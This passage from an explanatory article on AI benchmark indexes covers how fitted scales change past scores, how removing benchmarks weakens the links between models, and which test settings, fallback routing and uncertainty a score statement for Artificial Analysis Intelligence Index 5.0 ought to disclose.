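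But a fitted scale changes past scores in a different way. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 126 before the November change of method, while Globaia now lists it at 122. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the gap between them grew from 24 points to 28, although neither model had changed. The developer of a fitted scale should therefore keep a dated copy of every fit. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* recommends ADeLe, the method that rates items on scales such as logical reasoning, partly because adding new models doesn't change the old models' scores.

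Removing flawed benchmarks from a fitted scale also removes scores that link the models. Ho and colleagues had an average of 7.4 scores per model and required at least four. If half of those benchmarks failed a quality check, the average would fall to about 3.7, and many models would drop out. Corrected editions such as HLE-Diamond cause a milder form of this problem because they must enter the fit as new benchmarks, with no scores for older models. A developer can maintain the links by running new models on retired benchmarks for a while, as Artificial Analysis does with IFBench.

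Artificial Analysis now publishes two indexes. The Intelligence Index compares current models, and the Progress Index, launched with version 5.0, places models released since November 2022 on one fitted scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index for its charts of capability over time. Having two indexes is sensible because a test suite chosen to separate this month's best models is poorly suited to measuring four years of progress.

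### A statement to accompany the score

Many misreadings come from quoting a total without the conditions behind it. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka makes one simple improvement, printing a profile of the four categories beside each model's total. A fuller report would also include the test settings, which can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scores 23 points lower at its lowest effort setting than at its highest, while its cost per task falls from $10.04 to $0.98. The report should also disclose whether another model answered some of the questions. Safety filters passed about 8% of Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model, so Fable 5's published score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

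Uncertainty needs a similar explanation. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis put the 95% margin for version 4.0 at less than 1%, based on repeated runs of some models. That margin shows how much a score would change if the same model took the same test again, but not how much it would change with different items. The coding and science half of version 5.0 has 308 items. For a model that passes about half of them, a different selection of similar items could move the total by up to about three points either way. (The margin for the difference between two models is usually smaller, because both take the same items.)

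Here is a statement for the two leading models when version 5.0 came out.

| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0, 27 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Scores | Claude Opus 5.5: 58. GPT-6 Astra: 57 |
| What it includes | Nine benchmarks, mostly text and in English; 60% of the weight is on private questions or answers |
| Domain mix | Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, 25% each; software and command-line tasks make up 40% of the total, and no benchmark is devoted to mathematics or law |
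| Known error rates | No overall rate published; Artificial Analysis regraded CritPt v2 in November after improvements to its grader |
| Test settings | Maximum effort for both models; standard tools; no questions to a client or manager |
| Uncertainty | Under 1% from repeated runs, as estimated for version 4.0; up to about 3 points from the choice of coding and science items |
| Supports | Both models do better than Gemini 4 Argon (50) on this mix of tasks at these settings |
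| Does not support | That Opus 5.5 is more capable than Astra, that either has improved on a model scored under version 4, or that either can do a whole job |
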